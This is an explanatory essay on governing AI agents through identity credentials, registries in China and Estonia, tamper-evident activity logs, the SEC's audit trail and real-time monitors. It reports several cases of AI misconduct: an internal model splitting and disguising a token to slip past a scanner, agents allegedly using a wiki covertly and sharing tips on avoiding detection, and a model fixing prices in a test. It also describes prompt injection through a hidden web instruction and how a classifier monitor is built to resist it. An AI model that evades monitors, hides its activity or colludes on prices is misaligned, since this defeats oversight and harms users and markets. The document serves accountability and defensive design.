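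An identifier that is only a number proves little, because anyone can copy it. A credential adds a digital signature, which the issuer computes from the credential's exact text using a secret private key. The issuer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the text, but nobody can practically produce a valid signature without the private key. If a thief changes €500 in the credential to €5,000, the signature no longer fits.

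For the translator's agent, the process might run as follows.

1. The translator proves her identity to an issuer, which could be the state, her bank or an independent body, and approves what the agent may do. The issuer writes a credential that contains the agent's identifier and public key, a reference to her, the deployer's name, the permissions (read two accounts, pay out at most €500 a day) and an expiry date. Then it signs the credential.
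2. The agent asks the bank for a €200 transfer and sends the credential along. The bank replies with a random number, and the agent signs that number with a private key of its own. A program that had merely copied the credential could not do this.
3. The bank checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date. It checks that the transfer is within the permissions and that at least €200 of the day's allowance remains. It also checks that nobody has revoked the credential, as the translator might do if she stopped trusting the app.
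4. If someone later complains about a payment, the regulator takes the identifier from the bank's record and looks up the agent card. It can then ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down, which is how Chan and colleagues would deal with an agent that runs financial scams. If the fault lies with the user, the issuer can find out who she is.

The credential holds a reference to the translator and doesn't need to include her name. Her bank already knows who she is, but a shop that sells her printer paper only needs to know that the agent is allowed to spend €30 and that someone could trace its user if the payment proved fraudulent. The issuer can withhold her name until an investigator shows a good reason to see it.

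Several companies already offer parts of this process. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol from Proof that lets an online service request evidence of who authorised an agent's actions. The identity company Idemia wants every agent bound to a verified person or legal entity, with permissions limited in scope and time that the person can withdraw. These accounts come from the companies' own publications, so they are better evidence of what the firms expect to sell than of how well it works.

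Evin McMullen, whose company AmanTrue also sells such tools, wants a credential revoked in one place to stop working everywhere at once (McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*). If the bank downloads a list of revoked credentials every hour, however, a revoked agent may go on making payments for up to an hour. That delay is probably acceptable if the agent buys printer paper, but too long if it can spend someone's savings. If the bank instead asks the issuer before each payment, revocation is immediate, but the issuer learns when and where the translator's agent is active, and a breakdown at the issuer could stop every agent that depends on it.

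A €400 transfer to a fraudster could pass every test in the list, because an agent that has followed hidden instructions on a webpage still has a valid credential. McMullen concedes that an agent with a valid credential can still be badly designed. The signature also does not show which model is running, so a deployer could obtain a credential for one version and run another. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from software attestation, in which a computer supplies signed evidence of the program it is running. The bank could then confirm that the agent is running the registered version, but not that this version is well designed.

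### When an agent starts other agents

Suppose the translator's agent starts one sub-agent to collect receipts and another to fill in the tax form. The simplest arrangement is for all three to share one credential. The bank then sees a single agent, so if the receipt collector starts behaving oddly, the bank cannot block it without also blocking the others. The collector also gets permission to make payments, which it doesn't need.

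A better arrangement gives each sub-agent its own credential, signed by the agent that started it. The receipt collector's credential might allow it to read one account for the next hour but make no payments. The bank checks that the issuer signed the main agent's credential, that the main agent signed the collector's, and that the collector's permissions do not exceed the main agent's. If the translator revokes the main agent's credential, this check fails and the bank refuses the sub-agents too.

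If the main agent starts two sub-agents and gives each its own allowance of €500 a day, the three agents can together spend €1,500 a day even though each credential is within the limit. To prevent this, the bank has to count all their payments against the main agent's cap, which it can do only if each credential identifies the agent at the top of the chain. If the accounts were at two banks, the banks would have to share a running total or the translator would have to divide the allowance between them.

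The chain also covers only the sub-agents that the main agent declares. Chan and colleagues would record on the card whether a person or another agent started each agent. But an agent can call a copy of itself through an API, and if the copy never requests a credential, the card won't show that it exists. The deployer might notice the extra calls, but only if the copy runs on the deployer's own system.

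Chan and colleagues point out that each sub-agent is another possible point of failure, because it may malfunction, be compromised by an attack or stray from what the user wanted. An agent's credential could therefore state whether it may start sub-agents, so that an agent for sorting receipts could not start any.

### China's standard for connecting agents

China has published a seven-part national standard, GB/Z 185-2026, that covers much of this process. According to the Russian technology site iXBT.com (*Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*, 2026), the second and third parts cover unique identifiers and their management, from registering an agent and issuing its credentials to suspending, restoring and revoking its identity. Other parts explain how agents find one another, exchange messages and call outside tools. Agents must authenticate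 themselves before they interact, and their access depends on their credentials and the result of the authentication check.

More than 70 organisations helped write the standard, and much of its purpose is commercial. Companies currently have to build a separate connection for each pair of incompatible agent systems, and a common format would save them that work. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, that the market regulator wants a "closed-loop system" with unified identity management for all AI agents. Cao dates the release to 26 June, whereas iXBT.com says officials first presented the documents on 22 May.

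The standard is intended to cover all AI agents, but as of July it was only a recommendation. iXBT.com expects its effect to depend on how many firms adopt it, on compatibility tests and on how it fits with international protocols. The industry ministry's November notice on phones, tablets and wearables calls for a unique identity code on each agent. If the ministry uses this standard's codes for that purpose, the format will become compulsory for agents that come with those devices.

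An identifier shared by every copy of a phone assistant's version would let officials suspend a faulty product, while a separate identifier for each customer's copy would let them suspend one person's agent. Anyone able to read these individual identifiers at several services could also track that person from one to the next. A firm might have good reasons to want individual identifiers, for instance to cut off a single hijacked phone. Suspending an identifier stops a dangerous agent quickly, but someone who does her banking and taxes through that agent could lose access to both, so she would need a quick way to challenge a mistake.

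### Estonia's agent code

Estonia began with a more ambitious plan and has been scaling it down. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that Estonia would be the first country to give AI agents official digital identities, which he called AI personal identification codes. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reports that people would no longer have to give an assistant all their rights and data. They could restrict it to viewing data, preparing a document or drawing up a payment, or let it act only up to a financial limit.

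By September Estonia had dropped its plan to give AI agents personal codes. Anni Lehari, who leads Aruait, a €1 million state project on AI innovation, called the original announcement a communications tactic, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes and responsibility will stay with humans*. She did not want to attach the personal code, which is central to people's trust in the digital state, to a technology that could look very different in two years. She also said the state had no overview of how AI could operate within its roughly 800 direct public services and no secure way to allow it. Lawyers had harshly criticised the original idea. One, Peeter P. Mõtsküla, wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". Meelis Kull, a professor of AI at the University of Tartu, thought codes sensible because they could show on whose behalf an agent acts, but said that identity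 does not prevent mistakes and that people must be able to withdraw an agent's authority.

The bill that followed creates an "agent code", an additional code that a person registers for herself and uses when an agent acts for her in public or private information systems. A central database would show which agent is acting for whom. Registration is voluntary, and no service provider has to accept the code. At first only private individuals can take part, with one agent each. The government dropped an earlier plan to include companies and allow several agents per person.

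The limit keeps the first version simple, but it leaves out some of the agents that most need oversight. A company's hiring agent affects hundreds of applicants, while the translator's agent mostly affects her. Chan and colleagues suggest that visibility into business uses may matter more than into personal ones, but Estonia would start with personal ones. It is also unclear whether a sub-agent would share the code of the agent that started it, or what the translator should do if she wants separate agents for doing her taxes and comparing phone plans.

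The Estonian government allowed 12 days for consultation on its AI agent bill, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). The Government Office approved the draft by the deadline, but no ministry did. ERR News reports criticism from legal experts, the Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate. The strongest criticism came from Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's e-government systems. It sent 11 pages of comments, called the text deficient and contradictory, and warned that adopting it in this form would be dangerous.

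Cybernetica's main technical objection, which concerns the second step of the credential process, is that agents have nothing comparable to the tools people use to sign documents online. An Estonian signs with an ID card and PIN codes or an equivalent such as Smart-ID, which gives good evidence that she is the one signing. Arne Ansper, the company's development manager, said that registration alone achieves nothing unless the agent gets an equally strong tool for authenticating itself or signing. A weaker tool would be worse than none if people entrusted all their authorisations to it, because a thief could then get in by attacking that tool.

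Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, replied that the technical work is going on in parallel and that she put the law first so that it would not hold up the technology later. She said that if the technical group finds that agents cannot have their own means of authentication, or that it would cost too much, nothing will happen and nobody will be harmed. Her reply answers the complaint about order better than the complaint about security. An unused code does little damage, but Ansper is worried about weakly protected codes that people do use. A strong authentication requirement in the bill would have dealt with that.

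Responsibility for an agent's actions is also unsettled. Ats Albre, president of the Estonian IT and telecommunications association, wants certainty that the person remains responsible. If a robot vacuum cleaner spreads a dog's mess across the floor, he said, neither the robot nor the dog is to blame. This rule is clear and would fit a user who gave careless instructions, but it is harsher on the translator if a product fault made her agent misread a tax rule. If the register linked the agent only to her, the tax authority would complain to the wrong party. For faults that many users share, the database should also record the product, its version and the deployer.

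On 12 November 2026, Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to create a code for AI agents by amending the Public Information Act (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). Delovye Vedomosti's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that supporters called the plan bold and critics called it a PR stunt. At that point the bill still needed a vote in parliament, and the technical solution was yet to come.

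### Unregistered agents, stolen credentials and linked records

A voluntary register lists only the agents that people choose to register, and fraudsters are unlikely to register theirs. If agents prepare 300 of 1,000 tax returns and 60 of those carry an identifier, the tax authority sees 940 returns without one, and agents prepared 240 of these, or about a quarter. The authority knows that agents prepared at least 60 returns, but it can infer very little about any particular return from a missing identifier.

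Agents can also avoid the API by using a website the way a person does. Chan and colleagues suggest using tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, or requiring proof of human identity before risky actions. Both become less reliable as agents improve, since an agent might solve the puzzle or present forged or stolen documents. Banks and websites could refuse agents without identifiers, which would give honest users a reason to register but would not expose an agent that passes for a person. Some proofs can show that a user is human without revealing who she is.

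In September the Nightingale Collective, a research group, claimed that OpenAI agents had been using DseWiki, a website run by German programmers, as a message board since May. ERR News reports that the agents allegedly made 15,000 edits and shared tips on avoiding detection. OpenAI said it could not respond in substance because it had not seen the group's report. If the claim is right, a voluntary register would have done little to help the wiki, because agents trying to avoid detection had no reason to present an identifier. In the Hugging Face incident, the agent that created the improvised forum called itself PHASEONE10841. Such a name helps investigators follow one agent's messages, but nobody verifies it, and another agent could use the same one.

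A related problem is that users who run their own agents can easily give them false identifiers. Chan and colleagues therefore think independent bodies may have to certify which identifiers are valid. Their model is the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, including Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that does so automatically and for free. A free service would keep registration open to small developers. But an automatic check can establish only simple facts, such as who controls a web address, so a fraudster who controls one could still pass.

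Stolen credentials do more direct harm, because the bank believes it is dealing with an agent the translator has approved. The random number in step 2 stops a thief who has copied only the credential, but not one who has also copied the agent's private key or can sign with it by taking over the computer that holds it. Careless storage is a realistic way to lose a credential, as with the exposed logins in the Hugging Face break-in. Tight permissions limit the damage. With a cap of €500 a day, a theft that nobody notices for six days costs about €3,000. If the credential also expires every evening and the thief cannot renew it, the loss is €500. But daily renewal is tiresome if the translator has to approve it each time, and people who approve something every day tend to stop reading it.

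An identifier can also do harm when it works as intended. Suppose the translator's agent uses one permanent code at her bank, the tax authority, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a dating site. Each sees only its own dealings with her, but any two can use the code to match their records. Matching the pharmacy's records with the bank's would attach her name to them, even if she never gave it to the pharmacy. A rule of one agent per person, like Estonia's, makes such matching more likely, because the code then works much like a second personal number unless she can change it.

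The issuer could give the agent a different identifier for each service and keep the list that connects them. A pharmacy and a dating site would have no identifier in common, although they could still match the user by a delivery address or card number. An investigator with a good reason could ask the issuer to link the identifiers. Legitimate checks would also become harder. Two banks could not add up the agent's payments without the issuer's help, and a shop that had banned a fraudulent agent could not warn another shop by sharing its identifier.

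People would have reason to steal the list or demand access to it. Somebody could also be tracked without the list if every service looks up the agent in a central database before dealing with it, because the database can record each lookup. The translator's lookups would show that her agent visited the bank at nine, the pharmacy at ten and the dating site that evening, but not what it did there. Estonia could avoid most of this tracking by letting services check a signed credential themselves and download a list of revoked codes, but revocations would take effect more slowly.

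## Activity logs and central audit systems

An agent identifier can connect a faulty tax return to the translator's agent, but finding the cause of the fault requires an activity log, a stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs and actions. If the return omits a source of income, the log might show that the translator never mentioned it, in which case the mistake is hers. Or it might show that the agent fetched the right bank statement but skipped a line, which is a matter for the deployer.

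### What goes into a log and who keeps it

A log entry may record the user's instruction, a tool call (the agent's request to an outside program, such as one to transfer €200 to the tax reserve) or the result of that call. It may also record the reasoning the model writes as it works, or a change to the agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks. Chan and colleagues add changes to the model's weights, the agent's running time and the computing power it has used.

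Memory changes are easy to overlook. Suppose the agent wrongly notes in March that the clinic is one of the translator's clients, and in April it therefore treats a payment to the clinic as a business expense. An investigator who read only April's entries would see the agent reasoning sensibly from a false premise, but would miss the March note that introduced the mistake.

A model's stated reasoning needs more caution because it may omit or misdescribe what led to the action. A line such as "paying the clinic because the invoice is due" is good evidence of what the model wrote but weaker evidence of why it paid. The tool call and the bank's record are better evidence of the payment itself.

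Deployers and service providers can both keep logs. According to Chan and colleagues, the deployer's log is more useful for understanding how a tool changes the agent's overall behaviour, while the service provider's log is more useful for understanding what the tool does to the world. Service providers also have an incentive to keep logs, which help them redesign their interfaces to prevent abuse. Another possibility is a data trust, in which users, or representatives accountable to them, decide how others may use the records.

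McMullen argues that governments investigating an incident like the Medicare intrusion need their own records, because otherwise they depend on the account of the company whose agent was involved. This is convincing for a government's own computers, which can log access anyway. Keeping a copy of the log of every private person's agent would be a much larger step for a government.

Chan and colleagues would keep some logs long after an agent has stopped running, because the harm may take years to appear, as with a biased hiring agent. If a user starts a new agent with an old one's memory, investigators may also have to link the two agents' logs. But commercial pressure favors keeping fewer logs, and by 2024 some suppliers of language models were offering business customers services without logging, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A log deleted after three days would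 not help the translator who gets a letter from the tax authority six months later.

### One purchase at three levels of detail

Suppose the translator asks her agent to buy a blood-pressure monitor for at most €50 and have it delivered to her sister's flat, so that her husband won't worry. The agent opens a review page where somebody has hidden an instruction for agents to buy from a particular shop. The agent pays that shop €48, but the monitor never arrives.

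| Level of detail | What the log holds | What an investigator could learn | What an intruder could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The time, the agent's identifier, "purchase, €48, paid" | The payment went through and was within the agent's limit | When this agent spends money and how much |
| Actions | Also the search terms, pages opened, shop, product, delivery address and order number | The agent abandoned a well-known shop for an unknown one just after opening the reviews | Somebody probably has a blood-pressure problem, and where the parcel was going |
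| Full record | Also the instruction, the text of every page, the stated reasoning and a new memory, "user has high blood pressure, husband doesn't know" | The hidden text came just before the change of shop, and the user had not asked for that shop | Her condition, the secret she is keeping and any password that appeared on a page |

The summary would hardly help her get the money back. The record of actions would probably be enough for a refund, because it shows the shop and the product. Only the full record would let the deployer find the hidden text and protect its other users, but it would also contain what a blackmailer needs.

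Chan and colleagues suggest that a log might cover only actions above a certain level of significance, or only summaries or samples of the rest. A threshold of €100 would have missed this purchase. Choosing what to keep by type of information may work better. Most of what the investigator needed was on the review page, while most of what could hurt the translator was in her instruction and the agent's memory. A deployer could keep the text of outside pages for a few months and her own words for a few days. If she complained before her words were deleted, the deployer could preserve both.

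### Hash chains

A deployer whose agent has broken a spending limit has a motive to edit the log, and usually the means. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. In a chain, the software calculates each new hash from the new entry together with the hash before it:

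h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the content of entry number i, and h(i) is the hash the software stores with it. A toy function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the payment in euros and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 1. The translator's agent makes three payments, and the second, of €600, exceeds her €500 cap. Somebody at the deployer later changes that entry to €400.

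| Entry | Genuine payment | Calculation | Genuine hash | Hash after the change to €400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30 | 37 × 1 + 30 = 67 | 067 | 067 |
| 2 | €600 | 37 × 67 + 600 = 3,079 | 079 | 879 |
| 3 | €45 | 37 × 79 + 45 = 2,968 | 968 | 568 |

An auditor checks the log by recalculating the hashes from the start. If the forger changed only the amount, the auditor gets 879 where the log has 079. If the forger also replaced that hash, the auditor gets 568 for the third entry, where the log has 968. To pass the check, the forger has to recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards.

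A computer can do this in moments, even for a long log. The rewritten chain (067, 879, 568) is consistent, and an auditor who sees only that chain has no reason to doubt it. The deployer must therefore send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, who records when it arrived. If the outsider received 968 on Friday evening and the log now gives 568 for the same entry, somebody has changed an entry since then. The deployer could still have altered Friday's entries before sending the hash, so sending it hourly gives better protection than sending it daily.

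The toy function is too weak for real use, since a payment of €1,600 would give the same hash as one of €600. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The outsider cannot read the log from its hash. Someone might guess a short, predictable entry by trying likely amounts until one gives the same hash, but the software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry.

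A hash chain does not show that an entry is missing if the software never made it. If the agent also paid out €900 and the software never logged it, all three hashes would still be correct. The chain also does not show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Removing an entry from the middle of the log afterwards would break the chain, but removing the last one would leave a shorter chain that is still valid, which is another reason to store the latest hash elsewhere.

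McMullen wants a signature at each step, so that an auditor can verify the record independently of the agent and its supplier. The signatures would establish who made each entry, but they would not reveal a payment that was never logged. The auditor can find such a payment only by comparing the log with someone else's records, in this case the bank's list of payments. Where no second record exists, the auditor may never discover the omission.

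A deployer can delete old data without breaking a hash chain if the designer plans for it. The software can store each entry's text separately and include only the text's hash in the chain. After six months, the deployer deletes the translator's instruction and its random number but keeps the hash, so an auditor can still check the remaining entries.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify situations in which a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider to monitor the system after selling it and the deployer to monitor how it operates.

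The article does not specify whether an agent's log must include instructions, tool calls or reasoning. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The technical standards will have to provide such detail for agents.

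Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so if one firm supplies a hiring agent and another runs it, each keeps only its own logs. Article 21 lets an authority obtain a provider's logs through a reasoned request. The companies hold the logs, and the Act creates no central store.

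Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for some of the harms that agents cause. An applicant who learns a year after her rejection that a hiring agent was biased might find that the company has lawfully deleted the log. None of these articles requires a hash chain or other proof that a log is unchanged. Their requirements, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, do not apply yet and would probably not cover an agent like the translator's.

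### The UAE's agent control tower

The United Arab Emirates has chosen a central log for its government's own agents. On 14 October 2026 its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told a World Economic Forum panel in Dubai that every deployed agent must connect to an "agent control tower" and that both agents and humans carry out audits, according to the state news agency, WAM (2026). Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* quotes him as saying that the tower logs every action and "every specific thought that the agent thinks of", which presumably means the models' written reasoning. According to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026), he suggested that this was the first public mention of the tower.

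The programme around the tower is better documented. In May the Cabinet approved a framework for using agents across ministries, with a target of moving half of federal services and operations to AI within two years. The government then launched agents for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). A control tower would therefore have agents to log, but the evidence for the tower itself is the minister's own account. The news reports do not explain how long the tower keeps entries or who can search them, and they mention no fault it has caught.

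Reports of the panel disagree about who said that the institution that deployed an agent is responsible if it harms a citizen. Gulf News attributes the statement to Al Olama, while WAM attributes nearly the same words to Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba. Aben Pagar, of the consultancy Konexo, gives a more general reason for caution in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*. He said in June, before the minister disclosed the tower, that rules for AI in the Gulf states were often stronger on paper than in daily practice.

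Al Olama also said that no agent may make decisions that affect a person's livelihood, and that the government had ruled out agents for about 30% of its services because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. A tax audit can affect a livelihood. The National describes the tax agent as helping with data verification and reviews, so perhaps an official makes the decision.

The tower covers agents that the federal government deploys, and nothing in the reports suggests that it covers those of private companies or residents. A government that logs its own software is auditing itself, which is very different from monitoring the public. However, the tower could still hold information about residents. A full log of the tax agent's work would contain taxpayers' figures and anything about them that the agent flagged as suspicious, so it would need at least as much protection as the tax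 files.

The emirate of Abu Dhabi is building separate oversight for more than 50 of its government entities, with monitoring, audits and the ability to shut a model down. Najyb Al Maskari, the official in charge of cybersecurity operations, warns in Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026) that an attacker could manipulate an agent into a harmful action that appears authorised. If that action were a transfer of money, it would look normal in a log that recorded only actions. An auditor would also need to see the instruction behind it, which is an argument for detailed logs of government agents with access to money.

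### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States has much longer experience with a central log, though of orders to buy and sell securities. Brokers once answered regulators' questions on blue paper forms. In the late 1980s an electronic version, still known as "blue sheets", replaced them. It covers only completed trades, so it leaves out changed or cancelled orders. Later audit trails recorded orders too, but each covered only part of the market, and combining them was slow and error-prone because the records often had no common field to link them. This history comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), in which the Commission asked the public whether it should change the system.

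The 2010 flash crash temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The SEC needed nearly five months to determine the causes and in 2025 still did not know who was harmed, according to *Declawing The CAT*, Crenshaw's statement that year as an SEC commissioner. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT. They declared it fully implemented in July 2024.

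Exchanges and brokers report when they received each order, where they sent it, and whether it was changed, cancelled or executed. Each event has an identifier, which the central system uses to link the events into a single history of the order. A regulator can then follow an order through several brokers and exchanges, much as an investigator might want to follow an agent's task through its sub-agents and the services they use. Records of cancelled orders also help detect spoofing, in which traders mislead others about demand by placing orders they intend to cancel.

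The CAT's designers expected it to process 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the expected volume. Options quotes alone rose from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million.

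There is less public evidence of what the system has found. CNA reports that the SEC cited the system's data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, which means trading ahead of somebody else's order. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* that the exchanges told the SEC there was "no realistic fallback". FINRA (2026) likewise argued that no single market or self-regulator could supply an effective audit trail. The exchanges and FINRA know the system well, but they own it jointly, and a FINRA subsidiary runs it. The case that the system is useful for investigations seems sound, but a figure for the frauds it has exposed would strengthen that case.

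### The dispute over investors' names

The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) put customers' personal details in the central record alongside their trades. In *Statement On Proposed Amendments To The National Market System Plan*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2020) objected that the CAT "treats every American as a presumptive wrongdoer". She also expected hackers to attack the databases.

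The SEC phased out the requirement to collect personal details. In March 2020 it exempted the exchanges and FINRA from collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of American investors. An order in January 2026 made both exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign investors and companies, and allowed the deletion of personal details already in the system.

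Crenshaw opposed the 2025 change, calling it "wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime" and asking whether it would make fraud harder to spot and victims harder to compensate. The CAT still gives each customer an identifier, so officials can follow one person's trading across brokers and accounts, but they have to ask the broker for the person's name.

That request usually goes through the old blue-sheet system, and firms generally have ten business days to answer. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that a single response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. Removing names from the central record protected them in that record, but regulators kept using an older system that may protect them less well. The SEC is considering a new request system to replace it.

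Officials with access could also misuse the trading data. The CAT already has individual logins, limits on each user's access and logs of what users do. In April 2026, the SEC asked what else it needed to prevent a "bad actor" on its own staff, or at an exchange or FINRA, from singling someone out because of personal or political animus. It also asked whether AI could help detect such misuse.

### Lawsuits and the SEC's takeover plan

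Opponents have challenged the CAT's legal basis and its funding. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the system. In February 2026, the court agreed to keep that case on hold until mid-July.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the way the SEC had divided the costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Under the interim model, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third. The American Securities Association and others challenged that model in court the same month the SEC approved it.

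The SEC cut the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), partly by shortening how long data must be kept. In 2025 it let the operator delete data after five years instead of six, as Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) explains. In March 2026 it reduced this to three years, in an amendment that the SEC (2026) expected to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Deleting old records also limits what a thief can take, but it removes evidence of frauds that unfold over many years.

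On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and fund it with money from Congress. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative policy programme that called for abolishing the CAT. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC found the system necessary but hard to administer with 29 joint owners. Exchanges and brokers would report largely the same data as now, and the rule would allow only authorised regulatory staff to use it, and only for regulatory purposes. Investors might still pay for the system, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees that the exchanges are likely to pass on.

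### From securities orders to agents

The audit trail is encouraging evidence that a central log can be useful without names. Regulators can look for suspicious patterns under a customer identifier and ask for a name only when they find one. A regulator of AI agents could do the same, with the deployer holding the names. It would need a faster and safer way to request names than blue sheets, and it would have to build that system before removing names from the log.

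The CAT's 2025 budget was more than four times the original estimate because trading grew so much, and agents may multiply faster than trades. The cost per event was low, about $1.60 per million (the 2025 budget divided by the number of events in 2024). Logging agents could cost more per event, because an event in an agent's full log may be the whole text of a web page, whereas a CAT event is a short record in a fixed format.

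Direct control by the SEC would make one agency answerable for the costs and the security, but it would also leave fewer organisations able to object if officials misused the data. The proposed limits on use are the SEC's own rule, so a later commission could loosen them through the same procedure.

Agent logs are also harder to anonymize than stock orders. Without a name, an order consists of a security, a price, a quantity and a time, so it takes some effort to work out who placed it, although Peirce thought the risk serious enough to want better protection against it. The translator's full log would identify her even without her name, because it contains her sister's address, her blood pressure and the instruction not to tell her husband.

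## Automated detection and the regulator's own AI

Investigators can use an activity log to explain a bad payment, but the money may be gone before anyone reads the log. Real-time monitoring software analyses an agent's activity as it happens and can flag an action or stop it before it takes effect. A monitor need not store the data it analyses, which can make it less intrusive than a log. But someone has to deal with whatever it flags, and a monitor that checks millions of harmless sessions will flag many of them by mistake.

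### How a monitor stops a payment

Suppose the translator's agent reads a webpage with hidden instructions and then requests a €400 transfer to an account it has never paid before. The amount is within her €500 cap. The deployer's monitor might handle the request as follows.

1. The monitor takes in the transfer request, the translator's instruction and perhaps the agent's recent actions.
2. It applies the fixed rules. The payment is below the cap, so no rule stops it.
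3. A classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into harmless and harmful, gives the request a score between 0 and 1. The account is unfamiliar and the translator never asked for the payment, so the score is 0.7.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold. If the deployer has set the threshold at 0.6, the software flags the transfer. At 0.8, the money leaves the account.
5. If it has flagged the transfer, the software blocks it, pauses the agent and asks the translator, sends the case to an employee, or reports it to the authorities.

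A lower threshold catches more thefts but also interrupts more legitimate payments. The right threshold depends on the response to a flagged payment. Asking the translator about a payment takes her only a few seconds, so weak evidence is enough. Freezing her account or reporting her to the police requires much stronger evidence, so a well-designed monitor would have a separate threshold for each response.

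Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a monitor of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the monitor replaces most requests for the user's approval. The agent can edit files inside the user's project and take actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without being checked. A classifier examines every other action. It first decides quickly whether to block the action, and reasons at length only if it decides to block. If an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software asks the user, or shuts the agent down if no user is available.

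The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a webpage don't reach it. A separate program scans incoming text and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In the translator's case, the classifier would see her instruction and a €400 transfer she never mentioned, which is probably enough to block the payment. It could not check whether the account number came from a genuine invoice. Limiting what the classifier reads also exposes less of her private information, although her instructions may be the most private part of the session.

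Sub-agents need extra checks because a sub-agent's monitor may misclassify the main agent's instructions as the user's. Anthropic's classifier therefore examines a task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the sub-agent returns its result.

### Limits, anomalies and patterns across agents

Monitors are most reliable when the rule is a clear limit, such as the €500 cap. Their mistakes then come mainly from bad data, such as a payment the bank has counted twice.

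An anomaly is a departure from usual behaviour, such as a payment at three in the morning to a country the translator has never dealt with. The payment may be a theft, or she may be on holiday. Software can measure how unusual the payment is, but whether it is wrongful depends on facts that may not be in the data.

Harmful conduct can also consist of steps that each look normal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused the model's use and built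 a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than the old ones had. The company judged the rest low in severity but gave no error rates. A monitor like this has to retain hours or days of activity, so it loses some of its privacy advantage over a log.

Regulators can detect other breaches only by comparing several agents. Suppose four shops sell the same headphones for €48, and each lets an agent set its prices. The wholesale price falls from €30 to €24, but all four keep charging €48. When one agent cuts its price to €45, the other three drop to €40 for a week, then all four return to €48. Each shop's log shows an agent responding to its competitors, which is usually lawful, but comparing the four logs suggests that the agents punish price cuts, which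 may be a sign of collusion. To investigate, a competition authority would need the shops' prices and costs and any messages between the agents, but not shoppers' names. Even then it might fail to prove an agreement, since agents could learn to avoid a price war without communicating. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a business test, despite having earlier called the practice unethical.

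### Ten million sessions, a hundred of them harmful

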